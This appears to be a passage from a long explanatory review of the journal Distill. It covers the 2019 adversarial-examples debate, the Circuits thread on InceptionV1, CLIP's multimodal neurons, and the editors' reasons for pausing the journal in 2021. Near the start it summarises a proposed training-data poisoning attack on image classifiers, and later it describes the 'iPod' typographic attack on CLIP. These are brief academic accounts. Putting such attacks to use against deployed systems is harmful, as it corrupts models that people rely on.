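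He also built a case with no brittle features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet was trained until it matched the given labels, including the wrong ones, on 99.9% of the 10,000 training images. It then gave a different answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness arose as it memorized the wrong labels.

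In an addendum, Nakkiran describes how the original result could be used as an attack. In the relabelling experiment, a network trained on cat pictures that were altered towards deer and labelled "deer" learns to call real deer "deer". If the altered pictures keep the label "cat", the same network should learn to call real deer "cat". Someone who can invisibly alter every training image could therefore make a classifier mislabel real images without changing any training labels. Nakkiran infers this from the paper's figures and does not test it in a separate experiment.

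Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples. They wrote that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not eliminate them all. They also saw his result as support for their account. In their own tests of five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to mislead with the original adversarial examples. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since they do not mislead other networks and networks learn nothing useful from them. The claim left after the exchange is narrower than the paper's title. Useful non-robust features exist and ordinary attacks exploit them, but other adversarial examples are bugs. A footnote in the paper now credits Nakkiran with this point, although the title and abstract keep the stronger wording.

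### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images themselves are unaltered. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, used it to label the 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it mislabeled. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on clean test images. He also had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". A network trained on the clothing alone recognised 91% of real digits.

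Wallace attributed all these results to distillation, in which a second network picks up what a first has learned by training on its answers. The authors replied that this was nearly their own hypothesis. If the first network links green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog", the second can learn that link, which also helps it recognize real frogs. They used Nakkiran's images to argue against the stronger view that any labels from a trained network will pass on what it has learned. The labels on those images also matched the first network's answers, but a network trained on them did not gain the first network's knowledge. I expect a reader will find the 43.7% result less mysterious after Wallace's comment, but it does not refute the original claim.

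### What later work concluded

Later tests have mostly confirmed that some adversarial examples use non-robust features and others are bugs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how much an altered image changes the answers of four other networks trained from different starting weights. A large change suggests the alteration uses features all the networks learned, and almost no change suggests a bug. Weak attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly used non-robust features. After random flips, crops and colour changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong answer 95% of the time, but images built to mislead only one network went back to the correct answer in 86% of cases.

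The paper's second experiment has held up less well. Crawford and colleagues found that its supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features. Under a strong attack, a network trained on those images got 2.0% of images right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks without labels on images containing only such features. On Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive learning, one of these label-free methods, kept 7% of the performance it reached when trained on natural images, while ordinary training with labels kept 65%. On images containing robust features, contrastive learning kept 78%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This doesn't refute the 2019 claim, which was only about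 classifiers trained with labels, but it makes the word "features" look like an overstatement.

Others have tried to say what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis proposed that the cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. In toy models, adversarial training made networks represent fewer features, and they dropped the ones that the 2019 paper would class as non-robust. The 2026 paper still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open problem.

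### The discussion as a teaching text

The format's main advantage for students is that each objection comes with an experiment and a reply, so they can see which result bears on which claim. A teacher can describe three training sets (the paper's relabelled images, Nakkiran's and Wallace's) and ask students to predict the accuracy on clean images before they read the results. Students then have to say which explanation each result would rule out. The exchange also shows researchers narrowing a claim in public, which is rare in textbooks.

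A student can conclude only a limited amount from the friendly tone because the editors chose whom to invite, several commenters thanked Olah or one another for technical discussion, and the authors had the last word on every page. A critic outside this group might have challenged the difference between the title and the narrowed claim more strongly.

The exchange also took a lot of work. Some commenters spent weeks replicating results and running new experiments. In its July 2021 notice, Distill (2021) reported that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" when a review matters to the community and counts as a scientific contribution. Each comment had a named author, its own DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) and its own citation entry, so commenters received credit for their work. The editors based their remark on experience with a few volunteers and a much-discussed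 paper, and they would probably have found fewer people willing to spend weeks on an ordinary submission.

The editors had hoped to run more discussions of this kind, and the 2021 notice allowed for commentary articles in limited cases. Anthropic continues part of the practice by publishing comments from outside researchers alongside some papers in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

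## The Distill Circuits thread, 2020 to 2021

Distill tried a more open-ended format in March 2020 with the Circuits thread, a series of short articles about InceptionV1, the image network from the feature visualization articles. Chris Olah, who had moved to OpenAI by then, and his colleagues proposed that a group of people could try to understand each of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons and its connections. Feature visualization had suggested what single neurons respond to. Contributors to the thread also studied the weights between neurons and tried to work out how the network computes one feature from others.

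### Three claims about networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the thread with three claims:

1. Features are the basic unit of a network. A feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, and often to a single neuron.
2. Weights join features into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

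Olah and his co-authors took the form of their claims from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. They thought it was useful to state a strong claim even if it might turn out to be false.

Researchers disagreed about the first claim. Some took it for granted that neurons detect eyes or wheels, while others thought that networks mostly rely on texture or on patterns that people can't perceive. The paper by Ilyas and colleagues debated in Distill in 2019 supported the sceptical view. Olah and colleagues answered with detailed studies of a few features. They supported the second claim with circuits whose weights they could read, edit and rebuild, and called their evidence for the third "anecdotal".

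### Ten neurons that detect curves

Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and many doubted that they contain detectors for whole objects. Curve detectors are a modest step up from edges, which made them a good test case. InceptionV1 has ten in the layer mixed3b, and each responds to curved lines and boundaries at its own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

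1. *Feature visualization.* Images grown from noise to activate the neurons are curves.
2. *Photographs.* The ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation, and weaker activations go with flatter or tilted curves.
3. *Drawn curves.* The neurons fire for artificial curves near their own orientation, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. *Rotation.* When a photograph turns, one neuron's activation falls as the next neuron's rises, and together the ten cover the full circle.
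5. *Construction.* The weights from earlier layers spell out a recognizable method for detecting curves.
6. *Use.* The neurons that rely on curve detectors in the next layer detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. *Replacement.* Weights that a person sets by hand, following this account, produce neurons that behave similarly.

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Feature visualization shows what causes the neuron to activate, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, but it covers only the strongest activations. Photographs cover the whole range, but many of those that most activate neuron 379 show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. Its response to drawn curves rules this out because the drawings contain no clocks.

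*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) also tested neuron 379 against human judgement. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images, without looking at the activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. Almost all strong activations were for curves. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so strong activations are a tiny share of the total.

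The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size. If a neuron outputs 0 in 90% of cases, 1 in 9% and 20 in 1%, its average output is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, and the rare strong cases supply 69% of it. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's average output. Cammarata and his co-authors attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many images that he had put in other groups. That may be right, but he was the only labeller and an author, and the attribution pictures are built from the features of the previous layer, many of which are lines and curves. Labels from people outside the project would be a fairer check.

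The drawn curves also showed that these neurons, though generally reliable, are fragile. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change their activation by several standard deviations.

### Building a curve from weights

The previous layer, mixed3a, contains cruder curve detectors. A neuron in mixed3b has 25 weights connecting it to each of them, one for every position in a 5 × 5 grid. For an early detector with the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the curve, so the later neuron responds to a chain of small curves that form a larger one. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

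A simplified arch detector shows why both sets are useful. It has weights of +1 from an early arch detector at five positions along the arch, and −1 from an early detector for upside-down arches at the same positions. It subtracts 2 before the ReLU.

| Image | Early arch detector, total | Early upside-down detector, total | Sum after subtracting 2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete arch | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
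| Half an arch | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line, weak response at three positions | 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Wavy texture, both detectors fire everywhere | 5 | 5 | −2 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the wavy texture would activate the neuron as much as a complete arch.

All ten neurons have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match each neuron's orientation. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. Someone who understands one neuron's weights can largely predict those of the other nine, which greatly reduces the work of interpreting them.

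The hand-built version tests whether this account is sufficient. The natural circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying the trained ones. Edge detectors combine into line detectors, line detectors into early curve detectors, and line and early curve detectors into the final curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-built neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built neurons handle colour and texture less well, so the account leaves out part of what the natural circuit does. But the researchers probably could not have built them if they had misunderstood the main mechanism.

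Editing the trained network is a more direct test. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons combine the two to respond to heads facing either way. Olah reported in the same talk that when the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

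Reading weights also involves an approximation. Many of these neurons have a narrow layer between them, and the researchers multiply the weights on either side of it together, which ignores the layer's ReLU. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* how this can go wrong. Let x be the amount of fine detail on the left of a patch minus the amount on the right. A boundary detector that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) responds to a difference in either direction. Without the ReLUs, the sum is x − x = 0, so fine detail appears to have no influence on the neuron.

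### A car detector that dissolves into dogs

InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network. It combines earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and the position of each part matters as much as its presence. In a simplified version, windows have a weight of +1 at the top of the neuron's field of view and −1 at the bottom, wheels have the reverse, and a car body adds 0.5 anywhere. An upright car scores 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, while an upside-down car scores −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

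The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs, where one would expect a better car detector. Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Their other example is the cat-and-car unit from *Feature Visualization*. The pictures generated to activate it show cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars separately, so the neuron isn't responding to a subtle quality that cats and cars share.

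In the car circuit, the network first has a neuron that detects only cars, then mixes the car feature into neurons that also respond to other things, such as dogs. This suggests that polysemantic neurons don't arise only because a network fails to separate two concepts. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons. Sharing causes little interference if the features, such as dogs and cars, rarely appear together.

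Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to read. Suppose a neuron that responds to dogs and cars has a weight of 0.8 to a neuron that responds to cats and lorries. The weight might be there because cars are evidence for lorries, because dogs and cats both have fur, or for both reasons, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. If each neuron had five meanings, there would be 25 possible connections behind one weight. This is a serious problem for the second claim, and Olah and colleagues called it a major challenge for their programme.

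It also means that a search through single neurons will miss some features. The curve family in mixed3b has gaps at some orientations, which the researchers attribute partly to neurons that detect curves at two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined the early layers with sparse autoencoders, small added networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. She found additional curve detectors that fill such gaps, and she split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Her results support the first claim as *Zoom In* worded it, with features as directions, but they are evidence against treating single neurons as the natural place to look for them.

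### The same features in other networks

As evidence for universality, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected such a feature, so finding it in several networks is more interesting than finding curve detectors in them. The team also saw the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

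"Zoom In" explains that neurons in two networks can respond to nearly the same photographs but compute different things, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would. A proper test would identify the same feature in many networks and then show that the same weights connect it to its neighbours. Cammarata and his co-authors planned an article comparing curve detectors across models, but none of the nine articles that Distill lists for the thread makes this comparison.

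Some patterns recur because networks share a design. *Weight Banding* (Petrov et al., 2021) describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. The stripes appear in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet, according to *Three times Distill*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Voss and colleagues associate the stripes with networks that average over the whole image after their last convolution. Olah also mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, an early sign that such features might not form everywhere.

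Later comparisons only partly support the third claim. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, matched units by their activations and found common ones across image models with different designs and training methods. Language models showed less overlap between single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found consistent counterparts for only 1% to 5% of neurons, although these usually had clear interpretations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, studied circuits in small networks trained on an algebra task. All the networks learned circuits from one family, but which ones a particular network learned was arbitrary. Circuits found in one network are therefore useful guesses about another, but they need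 to be checked there.

### Neurons in CLIP that respond to writing

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), a separate Distill article, applied the thread's methods for studying features to CLIP. This OpenAI model learns to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space, an idea Olah had described in his 2014 post on embeddings. One CLIP neuron fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Other neurons respond to emotions, regions or religions. Some reproduce stereotypes, such as a neuron for terrorism that also responds to pictures of the Middle East.

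If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, the name should be able to substitute for the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by attaching paper labeled "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classified the apple correctly without the label, but with it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. The researchers called this a typographic attack. It requires a pen and paper, whereas the attacks in the 2019 debate required the network's gradient.

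It is less clear what the attack shows about CLIP. To classify a picture, CLIP scores each possible caption and applies softmax. Suppose the bare apple scores 3 for "apple" and 0 for "iPod", which gives "apple" 95%. If the paper label raises the "iPod" score to 5 and leaves the "apple" score at 3, "apple" falls to 12%, although the evidence for an apple is as strong as before. The picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", but no caption on the list describes an apple with a label on it. More descriptive captions reduce the problem considerably. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the system is for, but anyone who uses CLIP to filter or sort images has to account for text in them.

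Adding text to an image can also help CLIP classify it. When Stanislav Fort put the correct class name on each CIFAR-10 test image, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Invisible pixel changes still misled CLIP even when the correct label was on the image.

The method also left some of CLIP's abilities unexplained. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron and no combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that would account for this.

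### Chosen examples and months of work

The thread presents the circuits that the team succeeded in explaining. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 neurons, so this implies that they understood roughly a quarter of the neurons in later layers. The estimate was the team's own judgement, and they had spent only a few minutes on some of the early neurons.

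The Circuits researchers gave two replies to the charge of cherry-picking. First, others can use the seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors to test other features. Second, readers can click on any neuron in the thread's diagrams of the first five layers and see the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to on either side. This makes it easy to find neurons the thread doesn't discuss, but it doesn't show how much the connections beyond the top 50 matter. Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much the small weights contribute, and there are too many of them to inspect.

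The amount of labour is harder to defend. Cammarata and his co-authors expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on ten neurons. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. *Curve Detectors* argues that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance from its visualizations and photographs, and that the months went into details. But those first impressions need checking, because experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and others found that people who study such pictures still often predict a unit's activations wrongly. Few families have been studied as closely as curves.

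Programs can extract circuits automatically, but a person still has to work out what each circuit does. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes a method that scores connections by their importance to a chosen feature and removes the least important, leaving a sparse subnetwork. Andrade (2025) extended this method to find circuits for object categories in AlexNet.

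In discussing whether this work is science, Olah and colleagues compared themselves to early biologists with microscopes. Some of their peers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies with users. Olah and colleagues preferred to make falsifiable claims about one small part of a network, such as a prediction of what changes when someone edits a weight. This is a reasonable standard, and the curve and dog-head circuits meet it better than most work of the period. However, a well-tested claim about ten neurons is little help in predicting how the whole network will behave.

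### Learning from a thread

Distill described a thread as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays. Articles were short and could cover a single family of neurons, which would be an odd subject for an ordinary paper. Anyone could join the discussion on a public Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for small projects. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. The editors thought the format might be great or terrible, and planned to try it twice before deciding.

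The channel had more than 300 members by mid-2020, of whom Olah counted about 20 as active and about 10 as researchers working on circuits projects. It had more than 600 by January 2021, but the thread lists only nine authors. The thread also included invited comments from researchers in other fields. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, commented on an article about neurons that sort into separate branches and saw a "striking parallel" with pathways in the human brain, as Dynamically Typed reported.

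For a learner, the thread differs from a single paper mainly because its argument comes in pieces that can be read separately. *Zoom In* needs little mathematics, and a student who finds it convincing can go on to *Curve Detectors* for the evidence and *Curve Circuits* for the weights. A conventional paper would have compressed months of work on curves into a few pages and left out the failed labels and odd cases that show how researchers check themselves. However, nobody arranged the pieces for teaching. *Visualizing Weights*, which explains how to read the diagrams, came out after most of the articles that use them, so it is better to read it second. The full analysis of the dog-head circuit promised in *Zoom In* also never appeared in the thread.

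Teachers can make up for the articles' selected examples by giving each student a random neuron from the first five layers. The student uses the neuron's picture and its strongest incoming weights to propose what it detects, then draws three or four test images and predicts which will activate it most. Some students will get a neuron that fits no description, a case the curve articles don't cover.

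## Why Distill was founded and why it stopped in 2021

Distill's editors founded the journal on a theory about why researchers explain their work so badly. By 2021 they no longer accepted the part of that theory that justified having a journal. They stopped taking submissions that year, though Distill was still adding articles to its Circuits thread.

### Research debt

Programmers talk about technical debt when code that was quick to write makes later work slower. In an essay two days after Distill's launch, Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, applied the idea to science. A field goes into debt when researchers publish results without explaining them well, because everyone who comes later has to work them out alone. Their argument has five premises:

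1. Explaining and understanding trade off against each other. Effort that an author saves, the reader has to spend.
2. An author explains an idea once, but every reader pays the cost of understanding it.
3. As a field grows, keeping up with everyone else becomes too much work. People respond by specialising, and the field breaks into pieces.
4. A good explanation usually reworks the idea, which can take as much effort and expertise as the discovery did. A field therefore can't leave the job to one textbook writer or to people outside it.
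5. Many researchers would like to do this work, which Olah and Carter call distillation. They have no career path or training for it, because their colleagues don't see it as a real research contribution.

If all five hold, a field can reduce its debt by giving distillation the same credit as other research.

Olah and Carter express the second and third premises as a formula. In a group of N people who each write up one idea and read everyone else's, each person's effort grows as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining an idea and b the effort of understanding one explanation. Suppose a hasty write-up takes 10 hours to write and 5 to understand, while a careful one takes 100 hours to write and 1 to understand. In a group of 10, each member spends 10 + 9 × 5 = 55 hours if everyone is hasty and 100 + 9 × 1 = 109 if everyone is careful. In a group of 50, the totals are 255 and 149. With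 these numbers, careful write-ups save each member time in any group of 24 or more.

But a careful author in the group of 50 would lose time herself. She would spend 90 extra hours to save the other 49 people four hours each, 196 in total, and get none of that time back. Olah and Carter likewise thought the main obstacle was that researchers gain too little by taking time away from new results. They considered two other explanations, that researchers want their work to look difficult and that they dislike explaining, and rejected both based on their own experience, without a survey or other data. This lack of data matters most for the fifth premise, because if something other than credit was holding people back, a journal could be useless even if the first four premises were true.

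The essay's vocabulary spread beyond the journal. Raemon (2020) quotes the essay in *Distillation & Pedagogy* to introduce a category of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

### A journal that would count

In their launch post of 20 March 2017, Carter and Olah wrote that many significant contributions didn't count as academic work because no venue would publish them. They offered a journal, prizes for outstanding explanations, and tools for making interactive articles. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator, supported the launch. OpenAI announced that Karpathy would join the steering committee and that Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, was helping to fund the prizes. Distill also registered as a journal, and Nielsen expected its listing in Google Scholar to help authors get credit.

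Distill's effort to look like a real journal limited what it could publish. The editors wanted Distill to be the primary place of publication, so they turned away articles that had been formally published elsewhere in substantially the same form. A researcher with a conference paper had to write a different article for Distill, rather than an interactive version of the same paper.

Carter and Olah described Distill as independent, but outsiders saw it as Google's. The trade publication HPCwire titled its report *Google Launches New Machine Learning Journal* (Russell, 2017). In June 2018 Kent Anderson, the founder of a blog about academic publishing, questioned Distill's independence in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). He counted 26 authors on Distill's first ten items, of whom 21 were Google employees and 12 were editors of the journal. He could find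 no record of Distill as a legal entity, Google owned the domain, and the editors had not answered his emails.

Anderson must have counted authorships, not people, because the 12 "editors" are Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. Without them, Google employees held 9 of the remaining 14 authorships, or 64% instead of 81%. That is still a large share for a journal that presented itself as neutral. Anderson mostly objected to Distill's lack of independence, though some summaries describe his article as a charge that it was overhyped. He thought it could become a legitimate journal if it left Google and added an editorial board. Stephen Downes, who also called Distill Google's journal, replied on his website that The Scholarly Kitchen largely represents the views of publishing companies and that people already took Distill seriously.

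Mullenbach (2017), in *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, raised a milder objection that turned out to be closer to the reasons for Distill's end. He welcomed the journal, but he expected companies to hire people to explain and visualize research, which universities were less likely to do. He thought better tools would not help much, because thinking of the right analogy would still take time.

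### Review in public, with editors as coaches

Authors wrote their articles as web pages and kept the files in a repository on GitHub, a site that stores code and records every change. Reviewers commented there too, and the repository became public when the article came out. Anyone can still read Goh's exchange with his reviewers about the momentum article.

According to Distill's page for authors, an editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and peer review then took one to three months. Reviewers judged whether the article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated, and whether it was honest, including whether its general descriptions matched its results. After publication, readers could raise problems, and Distill could display a serious one in the margin if the author ignored it. The earliest articles had only informal review because the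 journal had no official policy yet.

Distill's editors also coached authors, which few journals do. Most researchers lacked design skills, so the editors helped them plan diagrams and improve their writing. The editors spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They did this as volunteers, on top of their research jobs. The authors often needed more than 100 hours themselves.

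In an update of 14 August 2018, Distill (2018) reported 12 papers, more than a million readers and 2.9 million views. That is about 240,000 views per paper. The papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which the editors noted would put Distill in the top 2% of journals. They called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes little can more easily publish only influential work. Distill had a very large audience for technical writing, but the figures don't measure what readers learned. Some articles came with notebooks, which about 6,000 readers had opened, or 3% of those who viewed these articles.

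The 2018 update already described most of the problems that ended the journal. Editors were spending 20 to 80 hours on each article and were overloaded. Some found it paralysing to mentor an author and also judge the article, and some authors had waited a long time for a decision. The editors had received 59 submissions for the prize, including whole lecture series, and had not managed to award it. They dropped mentoring from the official review policy, planned to recruit more editors, and expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as the team grew.

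### The reasons for stopping

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a hiatus, initially for one year. They had believed that a journal would earn academic credit for explanations and that this credit would lead more researchers to write them, but they had come to doubt both ideas.

Distill's editors thought that publication in the journal had hardly changed how seriously institutions took an unusual article. In their view, liberal institutions valued good work wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by publication in Distill. The editors gave no cases or figures for this, and the claim is hard to test because an institution can only be classed as liberal or conservative by how it reacts. Distill's authors were also a poor sample for testing it. If Anderson's count is roughly right, most early authors worked at Google, where promotion probably depends less on journal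 publications than at a university. Distill's record is therefore weak evidence of what a journal could do for a large group of academics.

The editors also concluded that authors needed time, and a rare combination of scientific and design skills, more than they needed a venue. The hours the editors had spent on other people's articles support this, as does Mullenbach's prediction. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) also names a lack of time and engineering support as an obstacle to explanations of Distill's quality. But a shortage of time doesn't prove that credit was unimportant, because a researcher would find 100 hours more easily if the result counted as much as a conference paper.

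The conflict between mentoring and judging is better supported, because the editors were describing their own work. An editor who had helped an author for weeks then had to accept or reject the article. The advice often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's basic structure. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have rewarded their work but made them unfit to judge the article. Distill dropped its mentoring policy in 2018, but the conflict remained, and every article still needed a lot of work from the editors.

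Articles by the editors caused a similar difficulty. Distill's rules kept editors out of the review of their own papers and put an outside "acting editor" in charge. Critics still saw these articles as a sign of corruption, and the journal avoided publishing several that the editors thought valuable. Olah or Carter is an author of three of the five papers listed in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*. One or the other also co-wrote *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the activation atlas article and *Zoom In*, so a ban on editors' work would have removed the core of Distill's interpretability articles. The editors suspected that for every critic there were many silent, happy readers. They may be right, but readers who enjoy an article can still have good reason to question how it was reviewed.

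Several volunteers burned out, which the editors blamed on conflicting goals and unsustainable standards. Their diagnosis is plausible, though unpaid work on top of a full-time job could have exhausted the volunteers even if the goals had not conflicted. By 2021 review had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's, and the editors were unsure whether it was worth the authors' time.

The editors considered finding other people to run Distill but decided against it. They thought much of the journal's value lay in its "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they would rather preserve it as it was than let the quality of the editing fall. They also worried that a half-active Distill might discourage others who could do better. Stopping completely left room for successors, and anyone could reuse the template. The editors presented no evidence that a new team would have failed. They admitted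 to feeling protective of the journal, and that seems to have been the deciding reason.

### Is self-publication better?

The editors believed Distill had done good through its mentoring, its template, its community and the articles written by people close to it. In their notice, they credited none of this to its status as a journal. They therefore recommended that authors self-publish most articles, on separate websites or on some future archive for interactive work. Authors could then publish quickly, in any format, and get better criticism, since they have reason to seek comments promptly and can ask colleagues who want to help. Journal reviewers are often overworked and gain little from a fast decision. The editors also doubted that peer review catches many errors, and considered it wasteful for the thousands of papers that only a handful of specialists will read.

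The last point doesn't apply to Distill's own papers, which averaged 240,000 views. The editors suggested that reviewers concentrate on important and controversial work, and an article that teaches many beginners a subject surely qualifies. Their point about colleagues applies mainly to people who have colleagues to ask. They conceded that journal review can help junior researchers who have no other source of feedback, but suspected it does so inefficiently.

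They pointed to physics as a model for the future. Authors in many areas of physics post their papers on arXiv, a public server for PDF papers. But arXiv works largely alongside peer review, because many authors post a paper there and then publish it in a journal or at a conference. It has also relied more on outside review since 2021. In October 2025 its managers announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. According to a press release quoted by 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, language models had made such papers easy to produce, and the change was mostly a stricter enforcement of existing rules. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July 2026 that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension.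 Some of them must then submit peer-reviewed work before they can post freely again.

Review articles are similar to teaching texts, and Distill published reviews, tutorials and primers as exposition. Anyone can still put such a text on a website. The editors could hardly have foreseen in 2021 how easy it would become to produce plausible technical prose, but the change weakens their case for self-publication, because beginners who can't yet tell a good explanation from a fluent wrong one now have more use for a sign that someone competent has checked it.

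Peer review is an imperfect sign of a paper's quality. *Position* (2025) calls for machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations, arguing that they accept, and sometimes highlight, flawed papers, which supports the editors' doubts. The paper also argues that disputes without a formal venue end up in places where nobody judges them impartially, which is a reason to want more journals like Distill. Distill's own review had limits too. It published *Feature Visualization* in 2017, and three years later outside researchers found evidence that ordinary photographs help people more than the article's pictures.

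A reviewed article gives a student some modest assurances. Somebody outside the team has read it closely, and an editor with no stake in it has chosen the reviewers. At Distill, the student can also read the reviewers' objections and see what the author changed in response. Authors who publish on their own site, as Anthropic does with its research on transformers, can provide nearly all of this, including public comments from outside experts, but they choose those experts themselves. Self-publication is probably a good choice for established researchers whose readers are their peers. The Distill editors' case for it is much weaker for articles that newcomers use to learn a field.

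### What still works

Distill's front page now describes the hiatus as indefinite and gives the journal's years as 2016 to 2021. The last issue came out in September 2021, two months after the hiatus notice, which exempted papers already under review. The site and its articles are still online.

The interactive figures are more likely to keep working than the notebooks. Distill built its articles entirely on accepted web standards, so the figures need only a browser. The notebooks for *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* need the Lucid library, which requires version 1 of the machine learning framework TensorFlow. On the library's description page, *Lucid*, its developers tell users to switch Google's Colab notebook service to that version. Colab has since dropped it, as Guillaume_M, a learner on the DeepLearning.AI forum, found when a course notebook stopped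 working. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Lucid as archived, with its last change in February 2023.

The original notebooks therefore no longer run on Colab as written. Volunteers have adapted a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2 but don't guarantee that it works. In 2018 the editors were especially proud that a reader could go from an article to a new experiment within minutes, and that part of Distill has aged worst. A teacher who wants students to make their own feature visualizations should test the adapted copy first or use a newer library.

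The text and figures are safer. The editors state in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* that the Internet Archive holds a copy of the journal. They intended to look into joining LOCKSS, a system in which libraries keep copies of one another's journals, but don't report having done so. The articles have a Creative Commons licence, so any library can store them without asking permission. Distill also moved each published article's repository, including the reviews, into its own GitHub account to preserve it.

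## A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits, 2021

With Distill on hiatus, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic published their next research on their own website. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for InceptionV1. The paper introduced much of the vocabulary researchers still use for transformers.

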